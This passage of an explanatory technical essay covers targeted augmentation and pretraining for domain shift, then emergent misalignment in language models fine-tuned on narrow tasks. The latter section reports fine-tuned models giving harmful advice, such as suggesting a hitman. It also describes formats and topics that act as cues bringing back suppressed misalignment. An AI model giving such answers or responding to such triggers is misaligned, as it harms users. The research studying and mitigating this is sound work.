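Pretraining determines which target points belong together, but not which group is the odd one. The targeted augmentation gives one point in each group its correct label, but can't extend that label to the other points in the group.

The combined classifier gets points 1 and 2 wrong. The augmentation always replaces them, so the fine-tuning objective has no terms for the source points. In their image experiments, Qu and Xie applied the augmentation with probability between 0.5 and 0.9, so the network also trained on unaltered images.

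### Pasting animals and shifting stains

The general recipe starts from a property z in which the domains differ, such as stain colour or distance. It draws a new value z′ that suits the target and changes the input to match. The probability of turning x into x′ is then

A(x′ | x) = Σ T(x′ | x, z′) · p(z′ | z), over all values z′,

where p(z′ | z) is the probability of choosing z′ for an input with value z, and T(x′ | x, z′) is the probability that the change produces x′. Every x′ for which the sum is positive joins the reachable set.

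In iWildCam, the wildlife-camera task on which Qu and Xie tested CLIP, the labelled pictures come from 243 cameras. The cameras don't move, so all pictures from one camera have nearly the same background, and a network may learn to associate a particular tree with a species. The augmentation cuts out the animal and pastes it onto a picture with no animal in it, taken by a labelled camera that has recorded the same species.

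Pasting animals onto backgrounds from labelled cameras makes new combinations of animal and background reachable, but a picture with a target camera's background remains unreachable. Pasting can help with such a picture only indirectly. When each animal appears against many backgrounds in training, the background is less useful for identifying the animal, so the network may rely on it less.

In Camelyon17, the task is to decide whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour. Three hospitals supply the labelled training patches, a fourth supplies labelled patches for choosing settings, and the fifth is the target. Laboratories colour the tissue with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, and the shades vary between hospitals. The augmentation, stain colour jitter, takes logarithms of the pixel values so that the contributions of the dyes are additive, then splits each colour into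 amounts of dye. It multiplies these amounts by a random factor near 1, adds a small random shift, and converts the result back into an image. The cells keep their shapes, so the label should stay correct. The target hospital's colours become reachable only if they lie within the range of the random changes.

### Moving a supernova farther away

The other two tasks use simulated observations from a telescope survey. Each input is a *light curve*, a series of brightness measurements in six wavelength bands. In AstroClassification, the model classifies an object into one of 14 types, such as a particular kind of supernova. In Redshifts, it predicts the object's redshift, which measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched its light and therefore indicates its distance.

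A reliable label requires a spectrum, a detailed measurement that astronomers mostly make for bright, nearby objects. Boone (2019) reports in *Avocado* that only 7,846 of the 3.5 million simulated objects have a confirmed type. The confirmed objects have a median redshift of 0.18, compared with 0.43 for the whole set.

The augmentation, which Qu and Xie adapted from Boone, simulates how a labelled object would look at a different, usually greater, distance. For a supernova at redshift z, it works as follows.

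1. Draw a new redshift z′ between 0.95z and the smaller of 5z and 1.5(1 + z) − 1. For z = 0.18, the range is about 0.17 to 0.77.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the measurements. This statistical model estimates the brightness, and the uncertainty of the estimate, at any time and wavelength.
3. Rescale the times and wavelengths by (1 + z′)/(1 + z). Moving from 0.18 to 0.43 gives a factor of 1.21, so a supernova that took 30 days to brighten now takes 36, and its light is redder. Then drop a tenth of the measurements and one long block, because the telescope can observe an object for only part of the year.
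4. Take the brightness at the new times and wavelengths from the Gaussian process, and dim it to match the greater distance. At twice the distance, an object looks a quarter as bright.
5. Add noise typical of the telescope at each wavelength, estimated from the target data.
6. Keep the new light curve only if the telescope could have detected the object, which means that at least two measurements exceed five times their uncertainty.

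Augmented nearby supernovae provide labelled examples of faint, distant ones. A supernova's type doesn't depend on its distance, so its AstroClassification label stays correct. For Redshifts, the label has to be changed to the new redshift.

The range for z′ limits the augmentation, which can move an object at redshift 0.05 no further than 0.25. The augmentation also can't produce examples of the four types that have no labelled objects, because changing an object's distance doesn't change its type. These types make up about 0.4% of the simulated objects. Boone didn't try to identify them, and they are not among the 14 classes of AstroClassification.

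### Results on the four tasks

| Target result | ERM | Pretraining | ERM with targeted augmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (macro F1) | 30.4 | 31.2 | 36.1 | 36.9 |
| Camelyon17 (accuracy) | 65.2% | 91.4% | 90.5% | 94.9% |
| AstroClassification (accuracy) | 61.3% | 67.8% | 67.5% | 79.9% |
| Redshifts (error, lower is better) | 0.320 | 0.277 | 0.286 | 0.247 |

The combination did best on every task. On AstroClassification it also beat Boone's classifier, which scored 77.4% and had won a contest with 1,094 entries on the same simulated survey.

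On the ring, the two steps together improve results by more than the sum of their separate gains. Only AstroClassification shows this pattern clearly, with gains of 6.6 and 6.3 points for the separate steps and 18.6 for both. On iWildCam, the separate gains of 0.8 and 5.7 points add up to the combined gain of 6.5. The separate gains on Redshifts also nearly add up to the combined gain. On Camelyon17, either step alone achieves most of the improvement. The final 0.8 points that pretraining adds on iWildCam are uncertain, because the 95% interval around each score is ±0.7.

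Self-training on the target data worked less well than pretraining. Qu and Xie tried it on AstroClassification, starting from the model trained with the targeted augmentation, and accuracy fell from 67.5% to about 65%.

### Why pretraining barely helped on iWildCam

Qu and Xie looked for an explanation in the connectivity of the domains, which they estimated from classifier errors, as Shen and colleagues had.

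| Task | Across domain (α) | Across class (β) | Across both (γ) | Gain from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 11.6% | 7.1% | 7.6% | 0.8 points |
| Camelyon17 | 16.0% | 19.8% | 15.2% | 26.2 points |
| AstroClassification | 28.7% | 15.9% | 9.7% | 6.6 points |

The theory requires both α and β to exceed γ. On iWildCam β is below γ, which fits the weak gain, while the other two tasks meet the condition. However, the shortfall is only half a percentage point, in an average over 15 randomly chosen pairs of groups. The sizes of the gains also don't follow connectivity. AstroClassification has by far the highest ratio of α to γ, but it gained much less from pretraining than Camelyon17, where the ratio is barely above 1. This comparison is rough because the astronomy models were pretrained to fill in hidden measurements instead of with a contrastive loss.

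The pretraining data may be a simpler explanation for the weak gain on iWildCam than the links between species and cameras. The iWildCam encoder was pretrained on ImageNet, which contains ordinary photographs rather than wildlife camera images. The Camelyon17 encoder was pretrained on unlabelled tissue patches that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) assembled in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. About 600,000 of those patches come from the target hospital.

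### Other explanations for the gains

None of these experiments measures the unreachable mass or compares accuracy on reachable and unreachable target inputs. The ring shows how Connect Later could work, but the gains on real tasks may have other causes.

Part of the gain may come from less overfitting. On iWildCam, the targeted augmentation raised ERM's score on familiar cameras from 46.4 to 51.4, almost as much as it raised the score on new ones. Unreachable target inputs can't explain an improvement on the source. But some of the gain does seem specific to the shift. Target scores on iWildCam generally rise with source scores, and *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) reports that pasting animals raises the target score by more than this trend predicts. The evidence is clearer for AstroClassification, where the augmentation lowered source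 accuracy from 71.6% to 68.8% while raising target accuracy.

Labels from outside the source also influenced the results. For both image tasks, Qu and Xie chose the settings and when to stop training by accuracy on a validation set from other unseen cameras or another hospital. Selecting with labels from a third domain may favour functions that transfer over others that fit the source equally well.

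If the augmentations work by connecting domains, they should raise across-domain connectivity, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*. On iWildCam, pasting animals raised across-domain connectivity from 0.7% to 25.4%, and its ratio to across-both connectivity from 0.33 to 4.03. Stain jitter raised ERM's accuracy by 25 points, but it raised across-domain connectivity on Camelyon17 only from 1.5% to 2.9%, and the ratio fell slightly, from 7.5 to 7.25.

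So stain jitter probably works in some other way, perhaps by making colour less useful as a shortcut. Gao and colleagues found that in the three training hospitals, a threshold on average colour helps predict whether a patch contains a tumour. Jitter varies the colours at random, which makes that threshold less useful to the network.

### Which parts of the background to keep

The background of a photo can be a useful cue to the animal in it. Wild elephants don't live in Guatemala, so a leafy Guatemalan forest is good evidence against an elephant, whichever camera took the photo. This can matter a lot when the animal is blurred or half hidden. Gao and colleagues therefore argue that an augmentation should vary background details unrelated to the label and preserve the rest.

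A linear model of a regression task supports this. The correct output depends on the object and on useful background features, such as habitat, but not on useless ones, such as the number of trees. Each camera has its own typical values for both kinds of background feature. With only a few cameras, the number of trees can correlate with habitat by chance, and more pictures from the same cameras don't reveal the coincidence.

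Let D be the number of training cameras, p the number of background features of both kinds, and B the extra target error of a model that ignores the background entirely. With unlimited pictures from each camera, the expected extra error depends on the augmentation:

- With no augmentation, or a generic one, it is at least B(1 − D/p) when D is less than p.
- If the augmentation randomises the whole background, it is exactly B, however many cameras there are.
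- If the augmentation randomises only the useless features, it falls roughly as (log D)/D once there are enough cameras for the number of useful features.

Suppose there are 5 useful features, 500 useless ones and 50 cameras. Without augmentation, the extra error is at least 0.9B, so the model gains almost nothing from the background. Targeted augmentation removes the 500 useless features, leaving only 5, far fewer than the number of cameras.

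Gao and colleagues call the task underspecified when it has fewer cameras than background features, but this failure differs from the one on the ring. The features in their model vary randomly around each camera's typical values, so every input has some probability in the source and none is unreachable. Only one linear function has the lowest training loss, and it is wrong for new cameras because the link between background and label is different in the 50 training cameras than in cameras generally.

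The experiments agree with the theory. On iWildCam, ERM without augmentation scored 30.2. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any labelled camera raised this to 34.7, and using only cameras that had recorded the same species raised it to 36.5. Using only cameras in the same country gave a similar score, 36.7, so the species rule probably works by preserving the habitat. Bird calls recorded in three regions showed the same pattern. Mixing calls with background noise from any region raised the score on new microphones from 27.8 to 33.7, and using only noise from the same region raised it to 37.8.

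### How an augmentation can mislead

An augmentation can change an image's true label while the training data keep the old one. If an automatic mask misses the animal, for example, copy-paste produces an empty scene labelled with a species. Blending two images can cause a similar problem. Gao and colleagues found that two standard blending methods, MixUp and CutMix, sometimes made results worse, perhaps because they distort the shapes of cells.

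When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Camelyon17 model on images blended pixel by pixel, target accuracy fell from 91.4% to 69.8%. Accuracy rose to 95.3% when they instead broke each image down into waves and mixed only the waves' strengths, which changes colour and texture but largely preserves outlines.

An augmentation can also join the wrong classes, as the generic one does on the crossed ring. A slip in Qu and Xie's appendix shows how pretraining can make this worse. Their printed formula for the targeted augmentation sends 1 to 4 and 2 to 3, but the errors they state require it to send 1 to 3 and 2 to 4. Under the printed formula, ERM would mislabel points 3 and 4 but could get the other four right, so its target error would lie between 1/3 and 1. Connect Later would spread the two wrong labels through the pretrained groups and get all six target points wrong. Source accuracy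 would not reveal the mistake, because the classifier trained with the printed formula labels points 1 and 2 correctly, while the one trained with the intended formula gets both wrong.

The choice of colour change matters on real slides too. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) reports that a network trained from scratch had an AUC of 0.998 on Camelyon17's training hospitals and 0.754 on another hospital. Converting every image to the same stain colours raised the AUC on the new hospital to 0.984. This approach moves target inputs towards the source instead of extending the reachable set towards the target. A random colour transformation of the same mathematical form, applied identically to every image, lowered the AUC to 0.631. Standardising the colour channels of each image, which requires no knowledge of the dyes, gave 0.987.

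### The benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

An ordinary network trained from scratch still transfers poorly between hospitals. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), ERM with random flips scored 96.8% on the training hospitals of Camelyon17, but 78.7% and 67.3% on the other two. Better methods have nearly closed the gap. Wang and colleagues reached 96.3% by mixing images from different domains, without using knowledge of staining. Gao and colleagues had already reached 97.1% by fine-tuning CLIP with stain jitter, although CLIP scored 96.0% without it.

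These scores are weaker evidence about hospitals in general than the benchmark's 455,954 patches might suggest, because the patches come from only 50 slides. *PRISM* (2026) notes that each hospital's tumour patches are concentrated in two or three of its ten or so slides. The shift also involves scanners as well as stain. According to *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), the three training hospitals share one type of scanner, while the other two each use a different type. *PRISM* tested eight large models for tissue images across pairs of these hospitals and found that how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy depended mostly on the target hospital.

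Results on iWildCam are much further from perfect. Wang and colleagues' method scored 36.3 on the target cameras, slightly below Connect Later's 36.9, although they describe their method as the best on all their datasets. Fine-tuned CLIP models score higher, and targeted augmentation improves them less. Copy-paste raised their score from 43.5 to 45.5 in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and from 42.8 to 44.2 in Qu and Xie's. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) still uses iWildCam as a difficult test, on which CLIP scores poorly without fine-tuning.

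Newer animal classifiers also lose accuracy in the field. Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026), in *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, tested models small enough to run beside a camera. Each was 9.6 to 26.6 percentage points less accurate on field pictures than on clear photographs. BioCLIP, a specialist model, was far more accurate than the general-purpose ones but still lost 18 points. Zhou and colleagues attribute the losses to the poorer quality of field images, which pasting animals onto new backgrounds would not fix.

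A regional system in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) scored much higher on new sites, with a macro F1 of 0.902 (90.2 on the scale used for iWildCam), though the two scores aren't directly comparable because the species and pictures differ. The system finds the animal, crops the picture around it and classifies only the crop, which removes most of the background instead of varying it. Its accuracy ranged from 89.4% to 91.3% across desert, savanna and woodland.

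## Language models fine-tuned on a narrow task

Companies often adapt a language model to their needs by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on examples of one task. Each example pairs a prompt with a response. The loss is the average of −log P(response | prompt) over these examples, so it falls as the training responses become more probable, and it doesn't depend on how the model responds to any other prompt. If every training prompt asks for computer code, two models that assign the same probabilities to the training responses have the same loss, even if one answers questions about marriage as it did before and the other answers them in a new way. The fine-tuning data therefore don't determine whether a new behaviour should stay within the task or apply everywhere.

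### Insecure code and harmful answers

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with code that had a security hole and no warning about it. For example, a function for copying a file also gave every user of the computer permission to change the copy. On new coding requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, which the original model rarely did.

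The fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It advised a bored user to look for expired drugs in the medicine cabinet and suggested a hitman to someone tired of her husband. A second language model rated 20% of the answers to eight such questions as *misaligned*, or harmful, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues, who first reported the effect in February 2025, call it *emergent misalignment*. The eight questions make the effect look more common than it is, because the researchers picked them for their interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

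Betley and colleagues trained three kinds of control model:

- The first learned from secure code.
- The second learned to comply with harmful requests.
- The third learned from the same insecure code, but in its prompts the user asked for security holes, for example to teach a class.

None of the control models became misaligned in a similar way. The third control shows that insecure code isn't enough by itself to cause it, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the misalignment depends on the intent the responses seem to reveal.

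The form of the question also affects misalignment. In another experiment, GPT-4o learned to continue number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil. Its misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same structure as the training prompts. Asking for answers as Python code raised the rate of misaligned answers in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected.

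### Why a general change can be easier than a narrow one

A linear model with two features shows how training can favour the general behaviour. Let the score of a prompt be a + b·c, where a higher score means a more harmful answer and c measures how much the prompt looks like a coding request. Coding prompts have c = 0.5 and ordinary questions have c = 0. Both weights start at zero, and the target score for coding prompts is 1, so fitting the training data requires a + 0.5b = 1.

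| Solution | a | b | Sum of squared weights | Score on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Fully general | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest weights | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

All three solutions fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent on the squared error finds the one with the smallest weights, which carries most of the change over to ordinary questions. The narrow solution needs larger weights because it can't use what all prompts have in common. It is also more fragile. Random changes to the weights, in proportion to their overall size, raise its training loss five times as much as that of the smallest-weight solution.

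Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the size and stability of these changes in real language models. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that general misalignment took a smaller change to the weights than misalignment confined to the task, and that the general solution was more stable. Soligo and colleagues could suppress the broad misalignment by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour, but it returned after a little more training without the penalty. The linear model would have stayed at the narrow solution, where its loss is already zero, but a language model never predicts its training text perfectly, so further training keeps changing its weights.

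Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution without a penalty. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice and varied the learning rate schedule. If a run had found a narrower solution, it would have been better aligned than another run that fit the training data no better. On sets of 200 or more questions, the largest such advantage in alignment was about 4 points on a scale of 100. This doesn't rule out narrow solutions that ordinary training seldom reaches.

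### Replications and failures to replicate

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 models with public weights. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, and compared the two versions on 240 unfinished sentences. Only two of the 12, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became more misaligned from insecure code with both random seeds. Three others did so with one seed. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were among the largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters each.

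Larger models also became more severely misaligned, with a correlation between size and severity of 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for reckless medical advice. The medical advice affected small models too, and all 12 became misaligned on the same sentences. However, many of those sentences concern harm and safety, so they are closer to medical advice than to code. Kaczér and colleagues also cite experiments in which models with only half a billion parameters became misaligned.

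Researchers disagree about when misalignment appears during training. In the Qwen model that Betley and colleagues followed, misalignment and skill at the task rose together for so long that they doubted stopping early would help. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment usually came late. In five of the seven runs with an effect, they could stop before misalignment became statistically significant and still keep at least 90% of the skill at writing insecure code. Stopping early never worked for medical advice. OpenAI doesn't let users stop GPT-4o's training partway, so for that model they cut the learning rate to 3% of its default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill. How broadly a model changes therefore depends on how training proceeds as well as on the data.

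Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little training on good examples quickly restores alignment. Most of that rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for response length.

### Shared features or distance from the training data

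One explanation is that a model uses the same internal features for many kinds of harmful behaviour, so strengthening one through training on code also affects its answers on other subjects. Betley and colleagues cite OpenAI researchers who found a "toxic persona" feature that became stronger after training on insecure code and was then active on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise traces the effect to features that exist before fine-tuning. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, by their contribution to misalignment. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in every fine-tuned model.

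*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single feature explains emergent misalignment. A direction in a model's activations that controls misalignment after training on medical advice was similar to the one for financial advice, but almost unrelated to the one for insecure code. Removing the medical direction from a model trained on medical advice cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised the rate to 15.3%.

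Li and colleagues propose that misalignment depends on how close a prompt is to the training data. They ran each model, before fine-tuning, on the training prompts and on 822 questions from real users, and measured how far each question's activations were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the nearer questions tended to get more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. For the original models it was −0.07, so the pattern was largely absent before fine-tuning. They also changed the format of the training data while keeping the content, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, which roughly halved misalignment on average.

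The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single question. Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best result from any layer of the model. For three of the four training sets, the nearer questions were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room for a harmful answer. Distance also hardly predicted which of several wordings of the same question would get the worst answers, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.07.

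The cause is still unresolved. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that differences between training set-ups prevent researchers from testing the explanations directly against each other.

### Benign data, a penalty or an instruction

Kaczér and colleagues compared several remedies on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after training on harmful medical advice, with one run per method.

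| Remedy during training | General questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 5% random benign examples | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| 5% selected benign examples | 1.5% | 52.4% |
| Penalty for departing from the original model | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Instruction to be evil in every training prompt | 9.8% | 52.5% |

Benign examples add terms to the loss for prompts outside the task. In the linear model, a single ordinary question with a required score of 0 forces a to be 0 and leaves only the narrow solution. Some benign examples are more useful than others. Kaczér and colleagues filtered out refusals because they made the model's answers less coherent, then selected examples that were much less probable under misaligned models than under an aligned one. The model still gave harmful medical advice with both kinds of benign data, so it did learn the narrow behaviour.

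The penalty in the table is the KL divergence between the new and original models' predictions. Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the training examples, so it adds no terms to the loss for other prompts. It penalises any departure from the original model, including the one needed to fit the training data. In the linear model, a penalty of this kind shrinks the scores on coding prompts and ordinary questions by the same factor. In the experiment, misaligned answers fell much more on general questions than on medical ones. Uniform shrinkage could still produce this difference, because the judge counts only answers beyond a certain level of harm, and the weaker effect on general questions would drop below that level first.

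The penalty can also block harmless learning. In another test, the model had to simplify formulas in which the arithmetic signs had swapped meanings. It got 30% to 38% right after ordinary fine-tuning, but at most 1% with the penalty. A penalty on prompts outside the task would let the model change more on the task itself, but Kaczér and colleagues didn't test one.

The instruction in the last row is an example of *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer adds an instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour during training and removes it afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with answers to maths problems that are all in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on them normally learns both habits. If each training prompt includes "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answers in English but still often uses capitals.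 Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general.

In the linear model, the instruction is a third feature that is present in training and absent in normal use. If its value is 2, the solution with the smallest weights puts most of the weight on it, and the score on ordinary questions falls from 0.8 to 0.19. The score on coding prompts without the instruction also falls, to 0.24. But in the experiments, the models kept the narrow behaviour without the instruction, as the table shows for medical advice. Tan and colleagues think this may be because their instruction described general malice rather than the narrow task.

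The wording of the inoculation instruction matters. On insecure code, Tan and colleagues found that an instruction mentioning subtle errors in the code prevented most of the broad misalignment, while a very similar one that didn't mention them had no such effect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a reduction from about 20% to 3% for GPT-4.1-mini. Inoculation seems to work less well on small models. Kaczér and colleagues report that it was more effective on a 32-billion-parameter model than on the one in the table.

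*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mixed examples in which the model describes itself into the training data. When GPT-4.1 was trained on unpopular tastes in art and music, which also causes misalignment, these self-descriptions worked better than either benign examples or inoculation.

### Misalignment that returns with a cue

A remedy such as mixing in benign data may only narrow the range of prompts that bring out the bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% benign conversations. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they told the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3%.

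We would expect this if the benign examples confined the change to prompts that look like code. In the linear model, the narrow solution gives a score of 0 to ordinary questions but 0.5 to a question with half as much of the coding feature. A question about boredom placed in a Python template mixes an ordinary question with code, and neither the insecure code nor the benign conversations contain such a mixture.

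The cue can be a topic instead of a format. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Later training on benign data removed more of the effect. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 benign examples gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python template, about ten times the rate without it.

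Inoculation can turn the training instruction into a cue for the behaviour it was meant to suppress. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to do so. When Dubiński and colleagues put the instruction back and asked unrelated questions, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Instructions with a similar form or even the opposite meaning can also bring back suppressed behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the prompts that bring back the most of it produce activations closest to those of the original instruction.

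The result also changes the interpretation of Betley and colleagues' third control, in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. Tan and colleagues regard such requests as a form of inoculation. GPT-4.1 trained on this data looks aligned on the usual questions, but Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when they presented the questions as material for a class. GPT-4o showed no clear effect.

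### How far the comparison with unreachable inputs goes

These studies discuss emergent misalignment in terms of generalisation, personas and forgotten safety training. Treating prompts outside the task as unreachable inputs is an interpretation. Zhang and colleagues come closest to it when they suggest that a model needs sufficiently varied and distinguishable examples to learn where a new behaviour should stop.

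The comparison holds for the loss, which has no terms for prompts outside the training data. New coding requests can't show whether the change is narrow or general, just as more sketches can't show how a classifier labels photographs. A few examples from outside the task can make a large difference, as a few target labels did for the birds.

Empirical risk minimisation describes a fine-tuned language model only approximately, because fine-tuning usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Stopping a little earlier can change the model's answers to questions unrelated to the fine-tuning task, so the minimisers alone don't determine the range of possible outcomes.

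A fine-tuned model also starts with behaviour it learned earlier. On the eight-point ring, points 5 and 6 had no labels before training, whereas GPT-4o already gave harmless answers to all eight questions. Its existing features determine how fine-tuning on code affects those answers, most of which stayed harmless. Safety training isn't necessary for the effect, since Betley and colleagues also found it in a model that had only been pretrained. But some of the harm may come from losing earlier safety training rather than from a new behaviour spreading. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, the small Qwen model gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time before fine-tuning, 1.3% after training on secure code and 4.0% after training on insecure code.

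Reachability has no agreed definition for prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning uses each prompt unchanged, so even a paraphrase of a training prompt would count as unreachable, although nobody would expect a completely different answer to it. Counting all paraphrases as reachable would require deciding how far a paraphrase may differ from the original. Li and colleagues' distance could be used instead, but it varies gradually and has no natural boundary between covered and uncovered prompts.
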